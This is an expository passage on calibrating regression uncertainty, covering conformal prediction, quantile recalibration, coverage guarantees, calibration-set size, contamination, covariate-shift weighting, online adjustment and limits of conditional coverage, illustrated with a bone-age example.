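Here Zᵢ is the PIT of the i-th calibration point. Dheur and Ben Taieb prove that quantile recalibration with this map gives the same upper bounds as distributional conformal prediction, which uses the PIT as the score.

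For a level p, such as 0.95, the conformal method sorts the calibration PIT values, picks the one at rank ⌈p(m + 1)⌉, and outputs the model's quantile at that value as the upper bound. Quantile recalibration outputs the point y where R(F(y | x)) first reaches p. R reaches p once at least p(m + 1) of the PIT values lie at or below its argument, which first happens at the PIT value of rank ⌈p(m + 1)⌉. Both methods therefore give the same upper bound at every level.

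By the rank argument, the new outcome falls at or below this bound with probability ⌈p(m + 1)⌉/(m + 1). On the 19 points, the 95% bound uses the largest PIT value, which comes from the residual of 5.0, so the bound is μ(x) + 5.0σ(x). Because Φ is increasing, sorting a Gaussian model's PIT values is the same as sorting its signed residuals. Recalibration and conformal prediction with separate ends therefore give the same interval, from μ(x) − 3.4σ(x) to μ(x) + 5.0σ(x).

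Dheur and Ben Taieb note that the other maps, including their own smooth one, lose the exact guarantee. For plain counting, which divides by the number m of calibration points, the resulting error is small on average. The recalibrated PIT of a new outcome takes each of the values 0, 1/m, 2/m, …, 1 with probability 1/(m + 1), so the share of outcomes at or below any level p differs from p by at most 1/(m + 1). This bound is 5 percentage points for m = 19 and 0.1 percentage points for m = 1,000. But an error of 5 percentage points is large in the tails, which is why the 99% interval of the previous section missed ten times as often as it should.

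In Dheur and Ben Taieb's experiments on 57 data sets, methods that corrected the model after training had significantly better probabilistic calibration than penalties added to the training loss. They attribute this to the conformal guarantee. This seems plausible, but most of the recalibration maps they tested lacked the exact guarantee. Fitting the correction on data the network had not seen may explain as much of the advantage.

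*Multivariate Latent Recalibration for Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2025) extends the equivalence to outcomes with several coordinates. A normalizing flow is a network that transforms outcomes into points of a simple distribution, and the method ranks these points by their distance from the centre. With m + 1 in the denominator, the resulting regions are again exactly those of existing conformal methods.

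### Conformal predictive distributions

A conformal interval is built for a single coverage level, but many decisions depend on the probability of passing some threshold, such as the chance that a child's bone age is below 136 months. Vovk and colleagues therefore extended the method to produce a whole distribution by running it at every level.

The score must now increase with y, so the signed residual (y − μ(x))/σ(x) works and the absolute one doesn't. As y rises past μ(x), the absolute residual first falls and then rises, and a cumulative probability can't do that. For a new input x, each calibration residual zᵢ marks a point μ(x) + zᵢσ(x) on the number line. If i of these points lie below y, and none is equal to it, the predicted probability of an outcome up to y is

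Q(y) = (i + τ) / (m + 1)

where τ is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the bone-age example, 136 months corresponds to a residual of 2.0. Of the 19 signed residuals, 16 are smaller, so the probability of a bone age below 136 months is between 16/20 and 17/20, depending on τ. The original Gaussian puts it at 97.7%.

For a new exchangeable outcome without ties, i is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m. Adding a uniform random τ and dividing by m + 1 therefore makes the PIT exactly uniform between 0 and 1, which is probabilistic calibration. This holds even with 19 points and a poor model.

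*Modular Conformal Calibration* (2022) describes the drawback of this guarantee, which is that the predictive distributions are discontinuous and partly random. Q is a step function that rises by 1/(m + 1) at each of the m points and never reaches 0 or 1. With 19 points and τ = 0.5, it equals 0.025 below the smallest point and 0.975 above the largest, as if 2.5% of the probability lay at minus infinity and 2.5% at plus infinity.

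### Gaussian processes without a separate calibration set

A Gaussian process supplies both μ(x) and σ(x), so conformal rescaling applies to it directly. *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026) uses this rescaling for models of atoms and molecules and considers some misspecification in them nearly certain. For example, these models ignore some interactions between atoms and describe each atom's surroundings only approximately.

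Simulations of this kind can take so much computation that setting points aside for calibration is wasteful. Full conformal prediction, the original version of the method, needs no held-out points. For each candidate value y of the new outcome, the user adds the point (x, y) to the data, refits the model, and ranks the new point's residual among all the others. The interval consists of the candidates whose residual isn't too large. In the ridge-regression simulation of Lei and colleagues, full conformal took about a thousand times as long as split conformal and gave nearly the same result, with average widths of 3.35 and 3.38 in the linear setting.

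Gaussian processes allow a shortcut in the refitting. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (Pion and Vazquez, 2025) studies processes that interpolate exact observations, such as the outputs of a deterministic computer simulation. Calibration can't be checked at the observed points, because the process predicts the known values there with a standard deviation of zero, so its intervals contain 100% of the observations at every level. Pion and Vazquez instead leave out one observation at a time, predict it from the rest, and standardise the error.

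They prove that, as the candidate value y rises, the new point's standardised residual overtakes that of each of the n observations exactly once. The crossing points are the steps of a conformal predictive distribution, so there is no need to try candidate values one by one. After an initial computation that takes time proportional to n³, each prediction takes time proportional to n², as in a standard Gaussian process, plus a sort.

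The exact guarantee requires the n + 1 points to play equal roles. Users often break this condition by fitting the Gaussian process's hyperparameters, such as the distance over which values stay correlated, to the same observations by maximum likelihood. The fitted values then depend on the n observations but not on the new point. Fitting the hyperparameters on a separate subset restores the guarantee but gives up part of the data saving. Refitting them for every candidate also works, but it takes a lot of computation and loses the shortcut. Pion and Vazquez found in experiments on benchmark functions that calibration on independent test points remained close to the target.

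Staircase distributions also make it awkward to decide where to run the next simulation, because the standard formulas for this need a smooth distribution. Pion and Vazquez therefore propose a second method, which keeps the process's mean and fits a generalised normal distribution to the leave-one-out residuals. One of its two parameters sets the width and the other sets how heavy the tails are. The Gaussian and Laplace distributions are special cases.

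This is standard-deviation scaling with an adjustable shape. It is smooth but has no finite-sample guarantee. To guard against intervals that are too narrow, a user can pick a variance near the upper end of the values that are plausible given the residuals. On one test function with 150 observations, both methods improved calibration on 1,500 new points without making predictions less accurate.

### Recovering a density

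A conformal predictive distribution has no density, like the step function that plain counting gives. *Retrieving predictive densities from conformal predictive distributions* (Tudor, Kurowicka and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from house valuation where this matters. If a house's record includes its sale price but not its energy label, inferring the label with Bayes' rule requires the model's probability density at that price for each possible label.

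Joining the steps with straight lines gives the same density jumps as in the previous section, so Tudor and colleagues combine three other corrections. The first moves the probability at plus and minus infinity to the largest and smallest points. This changes the calibration guarantee only slightly, since the share of outcomes with a PIT of at most p now differs from p by up to 1/(m + 1).

The second, called quantile matching, computes the conformal upper bound at only K evenly spaced levels and builds the distribution from those. Fewer levels give less noise but a coarser distribution, and the deviation can reach

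1/K + 1/(m + 1)

With 1,000 calibration points and K = 50, that is at most 2.1 percentage points. With 19 calibration points and K = 10, the bound is 15 percentage points. When K equals m, the method reproduces plain counting. The bound is then about twice the 1/(m + 1) found above, so it is somewhat pessimistic.

The third correction smooths the staircase with a kernel, much as the smooth map of Dheur and Ben Taieb does. That map fixes the steepness in advance, whereas Tudor and colleagues choose the widest kernel that keeps the smoothed distribution within a tolerance ε of the staircase everywhere. They prove that the deviation is at most ε + 1/(m + 1) when this smoothing is applied to the staircase with corrected tails. For one standard kernel, the best width has a simple formula.

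In tests on simulated house prices, whose true distribution was known, quantile matching gave less noisy densities and did especially well on statistics about the tails. The basic version uses the score y − μ(x) without a σ, so every house gets the same error distribution around its own mean. A score that also uses a predicted error size for each house gave more realistic distributions, particularly with small calibration sets.

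## How far the coverage guarantee reaches: size of the held-out set, reuse and changed data

The conformal guarantee of at least 90% coverage holds on average over the calibration sets a user might have drawn. The user has only one, and every future interval uses the multiplier q computed from it. If this set happens to contain too few large errors, q is too small and all those intervals are too narrow.

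### The coverage that one calibration set gives

Let G(t) be the probability that a new absolute standardised residual is at most t. Once q is fixed, the true coverage is G(q). If the residuals are continuous, the values G(|zᵢ|) are uniform on [0, 1], for the same reason that a calibrated model's PIT values are. G(q) is therefore the k-th smallest of m independent uniform numbers, which follows a Beta distribution:

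coverage ~ Beta(k, m + 1 − k)

The distribution of coverage has mean p = k/(m + 1), the average coverage given by the rank argument, and variance p(1 − p)/(m + 2). It does not depend on the model or the shape of the errors. Marques (2023) proves in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* that it holds under exchangeability alone if "coverage" means the share of an infinite sequence of new points that fall inside their intervals.

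For 90% intervals and three sizes of calibration set, the law gives:

| Calibration points m | Rank k | Standard deviation of coverage | Coverage that 95% of sets exceed | Rank for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18 | 6.5 points | 77.4% | none |
| 99 | 90 | 3.0 points | 84.7% | 95 |
| 999 | 900 | 0.9 points | 88.4% | 915 |

With 19 points, 42% of calibration sets give intervals that cover less than 90%, and 8% give intervals that cover less than 80%. The multiplier of 3.4 in the worked example could come from such a set, and the 19 numbers alone would not show it.

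This variation also affects checks on a test set. Section 2 gave a standard deviation of 0.95 points for coverage measured on 1,000 test points when the true coverage is 90%. If the multiplier comes from 999 calibration points, the true coverage also has a standard deviation of about 0.95 points, and the combined standard deviation is 1.3 points. About 95% of such experiments will measure a coverage between 87.4% and 92.6%, so a result of 88% doesn't show that anyone made a mistake.

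Marques also calculates how many calibration points are needed to keep the true coverage close to the stated level. For 90% intervals, keeping it within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 128 calibration points. Keeping it within 1 percentage point takes 3,448, and within half a percentage point 13,821.

### Choosing the rank for a stated confidence

A user who wants to be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage can pick a higher rank. The k-th smallest of m uniform numbers is at least 1 − α exactly when fewer than k of them lie below 1 − α, so

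P( coverage ≥ 1 − α ) = P( B ≤ k − 1 )

where B is the number of successes in m independent trials with success probability 1 − α. The right k is the smallest one that makes this probability at least 95%. With 99 calibration points it is 95 instead of 90, and with 999 points it is 915 instead of 900. The intervals then cover 95% and 91.5% on average. If the residuals are Gaussian, they are typically about 19% and 5% wider than a 90% interval needs to be.

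With 19 points, even the largest residual, 5.0, gives only 86% confidence, because all 19 residuals fall inside the true 90% range with probability 0.9¹⁹ = 0.135. Reaching 95% confidence requires at least 29 calibration points, and with exactly 29 the user has to take the largest residual.

In *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) quote a looser bound that doesn't need the Beta law. With probability at least 1 − δ, coverage falls short of the target by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)). For 999 held-out points and 95% confidence, this bound guarantees coverage of at least 86.1%, while the exact law gives at least 88.4%.

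### What it costs to assume nothing about the shape

Standard-deviation scaling also depends on one calibration set, but it uses the data more efficiently if the residuals are Gaussian. Both methods then estimate the same multiplier, cτ, where τ is the standard deviation of the residuals. Scaling estimates it as c times the root mean square of the residuals, and this estimate has a relative standard deviation of about 1/√(2m).

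The conformal multiplier is a sample quantile. For large m its standard deviation is

√( α(1 − α) / m ) / g(q)

where g(q) is the density of |z| at the quantile. Wang and colleagues derive the equivalent formula for the average interval width. For a standard Gaussian, g(c) = 2φ(c). Dividing by c gives the relative error, and comparing its square with 1/(2m) shows how many times as many points the conformal method needs for the same precision:

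α(1 − α) / (2c²φ(c)²)

| Stated level | Relative error of scaling, m = 1,000 | Relative error of conformal, m = 1,000 | Points needed, conformal to scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2% | 2.8% | 1.6 times |
| 95% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 1.8 times |
| 99% | 2.2% | 4.2% | 3.6 times |

Scaling uses the size of every residual, while the conformal multiplier depends mainly on the few residuals near the quantile. At the 99% level, only about 10 of 1,000 points lie beyond that quantile.

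Despite this efficiency, scaling is biased if the shape is wrong. For the Laplace residuals of section 3, the scaled 99% multiplier is 21% too small however many points there are. The conformal multiplier has a root-mean-square error of 30% with 99 calibration points, 18% with 199 and 7% with 999, compared with total errors of 23%, 22% and 21% for scaling. The conformal method is therefore less accurate with 99 points, where it has to take the largest residual, and much more accurate with 999.

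At the 90% level, the Gaussian multiplier is only 1% too large for Laplace residuals, so scaling stays more precise up to about 4,000 calibration points. With a few hundred points, scaling is reasonable for 90% intervals but risky for 99% intervals. Its bias would be larger for more skewed residuals, for which neither method's symmetric interval is ideal.

### Dividing the data between training and calibration

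Points in the calibration set can't improve the model. Das, Yaghooti and colleagues (2026), in *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction*, work out which split between training and calibration data makes the intervals shortest on average. They study the constant-width interval μ(x) ± q, which doesn't use a predicted σ. If the noise is symmetric, the average width exceeds its ideal value by a term that grows with the mean squared error of the fitted μ plus a term that shrinks as one over the number of calibration points.

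The best division balances the two terms, so it depends on how fast the model learns. In linear regression, the squared error falls as one over the number of training points, and the training and calibration sets should be about equally large. Flexible models learn more slowly and need a larger training share. Kernel regression predicts by averaging the outcomes of nearby points. With five inputs, its number of training points should grow as the 9/4 power of the number of calibration points. For the neural networks in the paper's simulations, the power is 7/2.

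These powers don't determine the training share, so Das and colleagues estimate it from small subsets of the data. They try several shares on each subset, pick the one with the shortest intervals, average these picks and extrapolate to the full data set with the known power. For 2,000 points this gives about 91% for kernel regression and 93% for neural networks, which agrees with the shares that produced the shortest intervals in 1,000 repeated simulations. On a data set of concrete strengths with 824 points to divide, the method gives 88% for a neural network.

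Splitting the data to minimise the average interval width can leave the coverage rather uncertain. On the concrete data, this split leaves 99 calibration points, so the coverage has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. On the simulated data, it leaves 140 of the 2,000 points (7%) for calibration. That is enough to keep coverage within 5 percentage points of 90%, but keeping it within 1 would take more points than the whole data set contains.

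The best division for linear regression is very different if the aim is to limit both the average excess width and how much the width varies between data sets. The training set should then grow only as the square root of the calibration set. Das and colleagues also don't account for learning σ(x), which a Gaussian model has to do from the training data. This probably favours an even larger training share.

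### Using side information to steady the coverage

Another way to reduce the variation is to use facts about the population that the calibration set reflects only roughly. Suppose hospital records show that 20% of scans are blurred, but by chance 30% of the calibration scans are. Blurred scans have larger errors, so q comes out too large. Wang and colleagues correct this by weighting the calibration points. They choose positive weights wᵢ that maximise Σ log wᵢ, subject to

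Σ wᵢ = 1 and Σ wᵢ h(xᵢ, yᵢ) = 0

Here h is a quantity whose population mean is known to be zero. For example, if 20% of scans in the population are blurred, h can be 0.8 for a blurred scan and −0.2 for a clear one. The weights are as equal as the constraints allow, and q becomes a weighted quantile of the scores.

They tested the method on eight simulated problems with 100 calibration points and compared the variance of its coverage with that of ordinary split conformal prediction. Knowing the means of some inputs and their products reduced the variance to 0.87 of the split conformal value on average. Knowing the mean and mean square of the outcome reduced it to 0.88, and knowing the mean predicted error size reduced it to 0.80, which has the same effect as adding about 25% more calibration points. Knowing the mean of the score itself reduced it to 0.42, which has the same effect as using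 more than twice as many points.

The largest gain requires the mean score, which is hard to get because it depends on the model, so someone has to run this model on many labelled examples (5,000 in the simulations). Anyone who holds those examples could calibrate on them directly. The method is more useful if another hospital has them and will share only the average.

Unlabelled inputs are easier to obtain. With 250 calibration points and 2,500 unlabelled ones, the best choices of h reduced the variance to about 0.80 of its original value. On three real data sets, covering steel-plant energy use, bicycle rentals and the running time of graphics code, taking the mean predicted error size from a separate sample reduced the variance to between 0.73 and 0.79 of its original value.

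These gains may not carry over to Gaussian models. Wang and colleagues used the score |y − μ(x)|, and facts about the inputs help only if the inputs predict which outcomes the intervals will miss. They didn't help in the one simulated problem with constant noise. They also can't reduce the variance if a model's σ(x) is too small by the same factor everywhere, because |z| then has the same distribution at every input.

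The weights also depend on the calibration data, so the rank argument no longer applies exactly. Average coverage is now guaranteed only to within an amount of order 1/√m of the stated level, although it stayed between 90.1% and 91.2% in the simulations with known means.

### Choosing the model or σ on the calibration set

The rank argument requires the score function to be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration data. Choosing or fitting the function with the calibration points tends to make their scores smaller than those of new points.

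In an extreme case, refitting σ(x) on the calibration set can reduce the coverage of a "90%" interval to 50%. Suppose the errors have the same distribution at every input, and the refit sets σ(x) to the absolute error of the nearest calibration point. Every calibration point then has |z| = 1, so q = 1 at every level. The interval for a new point is μ(x) plus or minus the absolute error of the nearest calibration point, and the new point's absolute error is equally likely to be smaller or larger than that.

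Choosing between finished models is a milder form of the same mistake. Suppose ten models are equally good, with independent standardised residuals, and a user keeps the one with the smallest 90% multiplier. Its coverage is the smallest of ten draws from the Beta distribution, which averages 78% with 19 calibration points and 88.5% with 999. Real models trained on the same data make similar errors, so their multipliers differ less and coverage falls less. Choosing the model on one part of the held-out data and computing q on another avoids the problem.

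Refitting a single factor is harmless, though, because it cancels out of qσ(x).

Laves and colleagues reused data in a subtle way, determining s on the same images they had used to decide when to stop training. They stopped where the mean squared error on these images was lowest, so the errors there are probably a little smaller than on new images, and s a little too low. With 2,000 bone-age images and only one such decision, the effect is likely to be small, but it could matter more for the 600 breast-tissue images.

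### When the errors change

Even a properly held-out set is misleading if new points differ from it. Suppose the calibration set is very large, the residuals are Gaussian, and errors later grow by 25% while the model's σ stays the same. The 90% intervals then cover 81% of new points, or 59% if the errors double. A larger calibration set would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the old errors.

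Time series are the standard example of changing data. Principato and Stoltz (2026) note in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* that sequential data often violate exchangeability because their distribution evolves. A model of electricity demand calibrated in a mild spring might be too confident in a cold winter.

Dependence between samples causes problems even without drift. The surgical-instrument data of Laves and colleagues contain 8,984 video frames from only six operations. Frames from one operation resemble each other, so the 2,248 calibration frames are much weaker evidence about a seventh operation than 2,248 independent images. The Beta law would greatly understate the uncertainty in coverage.

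Laves and colleagues compared a bone-age network that had a scaled σ with an ensemble of five networks on changed inputs. The two methods gave comparable results under a moderate shift, when they altered the contrast of the hand images. Under a severe shift, when they used the breast-tissue images of section 3, the ensemble's uncertainty reacted more strongly than the scaled σ.

These tests give only indirect evidence about intervals, because Laves and colleagues reported histograms of the predicted uncertainty but not coverage. Coverage is meaningless for a breast-tissue image, which has no bone age, so the only useful response to one is a warning. The true ages were known for the altered hand images, so measuring coverage would have shown whether the intervals still contained the true age as often as intended.

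A change in the inputs doesn't always break the guarantee. If σ(x) is wrong by the same factor everywhere, the standardised residuals have the same distribution at every input, so coverage is the same for any mixture of inputs. The guarantee can fail when inputs with an especially poor σ become more common, or when the way outcomes depend on the inputs changes.

### Contaminated calibration data

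Sometimes the new points are fine but some of the calibration points are wrong, for example because of labelling mistakes. In *Split Conformal Interval Length Under Huber Contamination*, Zhang, Zhang and He (2026) assume that a share δ of the calibration data comes from an arbitrary other distribution. They study how much this can change the interval width when the calibration set is large.

The threshold q is lowest when all the contaminated points have a score of zero, which puts it at the clean quantile at level (1 − α − δ)/(1 − δ). It is highest when they all have huge scores, which puts it at the clean quantile at level (1 − α)/(1 − δ). For 90% intervals with 5% contamination, the clean coverage lies between 89.5% and 94.7%. Contamination can barely reduce the coverage, but it can make the intervals much wider. With Gaussian residuals, they can be up to 18% wider at 5% contamination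 and up to 55% wider at 9%.

At δ = α the width has no upper limit. The same threshold appears on a small scale in the 19-point example. In the previous section, one labelling mistake left the 90% multiplier at 3.4. If mistakes turned the 5.0 into 50 and the 3.4 into 34, the multiplier would be 34.

Running the method with a miss rate of α(1 − δ) instead of α is enough to guarantee 90% coverage on clean data. At 5% contamination (δ = 0.05), this means a stated level of 90.5%. Zhang and colleagues credit this correction to Barber and others (2023) and show that it can't be improved without further assumptions, because for any larger miss rate, some contamination pushes clean coverage below the target, even with a large calibration set. The correction requires an upper limit on δ, which a user could estimate by having experts relabel a sample.

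Real contamination is usually less harmful than the worst case. Zhang and colleagues added points with shifted means, inflated noise, heavy tails or changed inputs to an abalone dataset. The intervals generally widened as contamination grew, sometimes sharply near 10%, but for most contamination levels below 10% they changed less than with deliberately extreme scores.

### Weighting by the likelihood ratio

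If only the mixture of inputs has changed, weights can restore the guarantee. Wang and colleagues attribute this approach to Tibshirani and others (2019). Each calibration point gets the weight

w(x) = (density of x among new inputs) / (density of x among calibration inputs)

The new point also gets a weight, but its score is unknown, so the method treats that score as infinite. The multiplier q is the smallest score for which the calibration points with scores of at most q carry at least a share 1 − α of the total weight.

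Suppose that, of the 19 ordered points, the ten in odd positions are scans from machine A and the other nine are from machine B. Where the model will be used, the ratio of A scans to B scans is three times as high as in the held-out set, so A scans get weight 3 and B scans get weight 1. For a new A scan, the total weight is 30 + 9 + 3 = 42, and 90% of this is 37.8. The points up to 3.4 have a total weight of only 36, so q rises to 5.0. For a new B scan, the total is 40 and 90% of it is exactly 36, so q stays at 3.4.

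The method relies on two strong assumptions, that the distribution of outcomes at each input is unchanged and that the weights are known. In practice the user usually has to estimate the weights, for instance from unlabelled images, and the guarantee is then only approximate. Weighting also can't help with inputs that never occur in the calibration data. Even where it works, it reduces the effective size of the calibration set. With these weights the 19 points are equivalent to about 39²/99 ≈ 15 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula (Σw)²/Σw².

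### Adjusting the level online

If outcomes arrive soon after the predictions, a user can correct the level as they go. Gibbs and Candès proposed this in 2021 as adaptive conformal inference. After each outcome, the method updates the miss rate that it uses for the next interval:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − miss_t)

Here miss_t is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the miss rate by 0.009, which widens the next interval. A hit raises the rate by 0.001, so nine hits cancel one miss.

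The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over T rounds, the share of misses minus α equals (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(γT). The method outputs the whole number line when α_t is 0 or below and the empty set when α_t is 1 or above, so α_t stays between −γ and 1 + γ. With γ = 0.01 and α₁ = α = 0.10, the share of misses over 10,000 rounds is within 0.91 percentage points of 10%. This holds for any model and any sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary picks.

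The guarantee only covers the average over a long run, so the intervals could miss for weeks and make up for it with higher coverage later. It also doesn't limit their width. A forecaster could get exactly 90% coverage with useless intervals by outputting the whole number line nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time.

Principato and Stoltz describe the lack of guarantees on width as a general weakness of such methods. They cite a 2026 proof by Srinivas that no useful guarantee is possible without assumptions about the data. Their strategy treats forecasting as a repeated game between the forecaster and the source of outcomes. It maintains long-run coverage for any sequence, and its guarantee on average width is stronger when the data are more regular.

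Online adjustment needs each outcome before the next prediction, so it suits electricity demand better than a medical model whose outcomes take months to confirm. If a hospital's new scanner changes the errors in an unknown way, the hospital can't use likelihood-ratio weights either, because the relation between image and outcome may have changed. It needs new labelled scans, and 29 independent ones are enough for 95% confidence that the interval covers at least 90% of outcomes, if the hospital accepts the largest residual as its multiplier.

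## Calibration for particular inputs

Standard-deviation scaling, quantile recalibration and conformal rescaling all apply the same correction to every input. Suppose a model predicts the same σ for every scan, but half the scans are clear and half are blurred. On clear scans the errors are Gaussian with a true standard deviation of 0.5σ, and on blurred scans they are Gaussian with 2σ. With ample calibration data, the mean of z² is (0.25 + 4)/2 = 2.125, so scaling gives s = 1.46, while conformal rescaling gives q = 2.56. The 90% intervals then have these coverages:

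| Correction | Half-width, clear | Half-width, blurred | Coverage, clear | Coverage, blurred | Coverage, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.64σ | 1.64σ | 99.9% | 59% | 79% |
| One factor, s = 1.46 | 2.40σ | 2.40σ | 100% | 77% | 88% |
| Conformal, q = 2.56 | 2.56σ | 2.56σ | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Separate factors, 0.5 and 2 | 0.82σ | 3.29σ | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The conformal intervals achieve their guaranteed 90% coverage on average, but they miss the true value for one blurred scan in five. Using separate factors for blurred scans and other scans corrects the coverage of both groups and makes the intervals 20% narrower on average than the conformal ones (a half-width of 2.06σ instead of 2.56σ).

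### Goals of increasing strength

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor whose statements are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of the patients under 25. This can happen if that group is small and the statements are right for more than 95% of older patients, so the average is misleading for a 20-year-old patient.

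Several goals fall between coverage on average and coverage for each patient. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest and shows whether the conformal intervals in the scan example meet them.

| 90% intervals should hold 90% of outcomes | Met in the scan example? |
|---|---|
| on average over all inputs | yes |
| within each group on a given list | no, if the list separates clear from blurred scans |
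| among inputs with the same σ | yes |
| among inputs with the same predicted distribution | yes, if blur is unrelated to μ |
| at each input x | no |

Coverage at each x implies the other kinds of coverage below. Coverage among inputs with the same predicted distribution implies coverage among inputs with the same σ, which implies coverage on average. Coverage for listed groups doesn't fit neatly into this order, because inputs with the same predicted distribution can be in different groups, as they are with blur here.

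Distribution calibration extends the fourth goal from 90% intervals to the whole distribution. Kuleshov and Deshpande write the condition as

P( Y ≤ y | F_X = F ) = F(y) for all y and all F

where F_X is the distribution that the model predicts at input X. In the scan example, quantile recalibration achieves even this. It turns every forecast into an equal mixture of the two Gaussians, and among all scans with the same forecast, the outcomes do follow that mixture. The ENCE, which compares σ with the errors in bins of σ, would be zero in the long run too. No test that uses only forecasts and outcomes can therefore find a fault in this model. One has to look at the inputs, and notice the blur.

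### Why no method can promise coverage at every input

If a method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α at every x, for every possible distribution of the data, then its intervals have infinite expected length. This holds whenever no single input value has positive probability, which is the normal case for continuous inputs. Barber and colleagues credit this result to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman.

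Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. Let x be any input and y any outcome, even an implausible one such as a bone age of 10,000 months. Let P be the real distribution, and let P′ return the point (x, y) with a tiny probability ε and otherwise draw from P. Under P′, the input x has positive probability and its outcome is always y. The guarantee also covers P′, so with data from P′, the interval at x must include y with probability at least 1 − α.

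However, a sample of n points from P′ contains the planted point with probability at most nε. With 1,000 points and an ε of one in a million, that is 0.1%. The method must therefore behave nearly the same on data from P as on data from P′, so its interval at the planted input must include y with probability at least 1 − α − nε. Since ε can be as small as we like, this probability is at least 1 − α. This holds for every y, so the interval has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α.

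The useless forecaster of the previous section, which outputs the whole number line at random nine times out of ten, does equally well and gives exactly 90% coverage at every x. By the theorem, a method that meets the guarantee for every distribution can't give short intervals, even when the real distribution is smooth and simple.

### Coverage in every large subgroup

It may be enough to ensure coverage for groups above a certain size. Barber and colleagues consider methods that guarantee coverage of at least 1 − α in every group of inputs that makes up at least a share δ of the population, including arbitrary groups that nobody would think to name.

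Raising marginal coverage can guarantee a chosen level of coverage in every sufficiently large group. If the intervals miss at most a share αδ of all outcomes, then a group that makes up a share δ of the population has a miss rate of at most αδ/δ = α, even if all the misses fall in that group. For 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, so the user needs 99.5% intervals. For Gaussian errors, this raises the multiplier on the standard deviation from 1.96 to 2.81, which makes the intervals 43% wider.

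Barber and colleagues prove that nothing essentially cheaper exists. Let L(p) be the smallest average length with which someone who knew the true distribution could achieve marginal coverage p. Then any method with the subgroup guarantee has an expected length of at least the smallest value, over c between 0 and 1, of

(1 − α)/(1 − cα) · L(1 − cαδ)

The constant c allows for methods that sometimes output the empty set at random and make up for it with wider intervals at other times. This doesn't help in the Gaussian example with constant noise, where the minimum is at c = 1 and the bound is the length of the 99.5% interval. The ordinary 95% interval has the right coverage at every x in that example, but we can't know this without assumptions.

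The proof shows that protecting every group of inputs also means protecting every group of outcomes:

1. Draw a very large number M of points from the true distribution P, and define a new distribution that picks one of these M points at random each time. All M inputs are different, so under the new distribution the input determines the outcome.
2. Take any set B of pairs (x, y) with a share of more than δ, such as all the outcomes in the far tails. Under the new distribution, the inputs of the drawn points in B form a group of inputs, almost certainly with a share of at least δ. The method must therefore cover at least 1 − α of the outcomes in B.
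3. A sample of n + 1 points from the new distribution contains a repeated point with probability at most n(n + 1)/(2M). If M is much larger than n², the sample looks like one from P, so the method must cover at least 1 − α of the outcomes in B under P as well.

Now let B consist of the outcomes that the intervals miss, topped up with others if they make up less than δ. The method must cover a share 1 − α of B, so the misses make up at most αδ of all outcomes. (This last step is for intervals that don't vary with the training sample. The full proof also handles those that do.)

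Both proofs assume that the inputs are continuous and that the guarantee must hold for every distribution. The proof for single inputs uses a distribution with a spike at one x, and the subgroup proof uses one where outcomes jump erratically between neighbouring inputs. Few people expect a child's bone age to behave like either, but the data can't rule these distributions out, so a method has to assume they don't occur.

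### What an assumption about the noise buys

If the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly with x, a method can learn the right interval at x from nearby points. Barber and colleagues cite several papers whose methods achieve conditional coverage this way, but only in the limit of infinite data.

Another possible assumption is that the noise has the same shape everywhere and only its size depends on x. Braun, Berta and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate Standardized Residuals for Conformal Prediction*, show that errors divided by their true standard deviation are independent of x exactly when

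Y = f(X) + T(X)·W

where W is noise with mean 0 and variance 1 that does not depend on X. For such data, conformal rescaling approaches the stated coverage at almost every x as the training and calibration sets grow. The theorem also requires the model's μ and σ to converge to the true values uniformly over all inputs, which Braun and colleagues acknowledge is a strong condition.

The scan example has noise of this form, since the errors are Gaussian for both clear and blurred scans. Conformal rescaling fails there only because the model's σ is wrong by different factors for the two kinds of scan. A model that had learned to predict a σ four times as large for blurred scans would need only one multiplier. But if the shape of the error distribution changes with x, even a perfect σ isn't enough. For example, if errors are Gaussian at some inputs and Laplace at others, the correct multipliers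 for 99% intervals are 2.58 and 3.26, so no single q is correct for both.

### A factor for each range of σ

A modest step beyond one factor is to let the factor depend on σ. Pernot (2023), in *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty*, tests a method by Frenkel and Goldberger, who adapted it from classification:

1. Sort the calibration points by σ and divide them into bins of equal size.
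2. In each bin, compute the root mean square of z.
3. Multiply each new σ by the factor of the bin it falls into.

Fitting a separate scaling factor for each bin is the same as ordinary scaling when there is only one bin. If every calibration point has its own bin, each factor just reproduces that point's error and doesn't generalize to new inputs.

For the 19 points, suppose again that σ is 2 months for the points in odd places and 8 months for the others. The factors are then 2.14 and 1.76 instead of 1.97 for both, so the corrected σ values are 4.3 and 14.1 months. The factor for the small σ is larger only because of the residual of 5.0, without which it would be 1.53.

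In *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction*, Busk, Jørgensen and colleagues (2021) use isotonic regression instead of fixed bins. They fit the non-decreasing function f that best predicts the squared error from σ² on the calibration set, then replace each σ² with f(σ²). For example, if five points in order of increasing σ have squared errors of 2, 1, 12, 30 and 24, the method averages neighbours that are in the wrong order and returns 1.5, 1.5, 12, 27 and 27. The correction can create ties but never reverses the ranking of two inputs by σ, whereas bin-wise factors can do so near the edge of a bin.

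Quantile recalibration also uses isotonic regression, but it fits the curve to the PIT values and keeps the ratios between σ values. Isotonic regression of squared errors can change these ratios. If σ were random, as in the synthetic experiment of Levi and colleagues, the squared error would be unrelated to σ and the fitted curve would be nearly flat. The corrected forecasts would then all have about the same σ, which is uninformative but not misleading.

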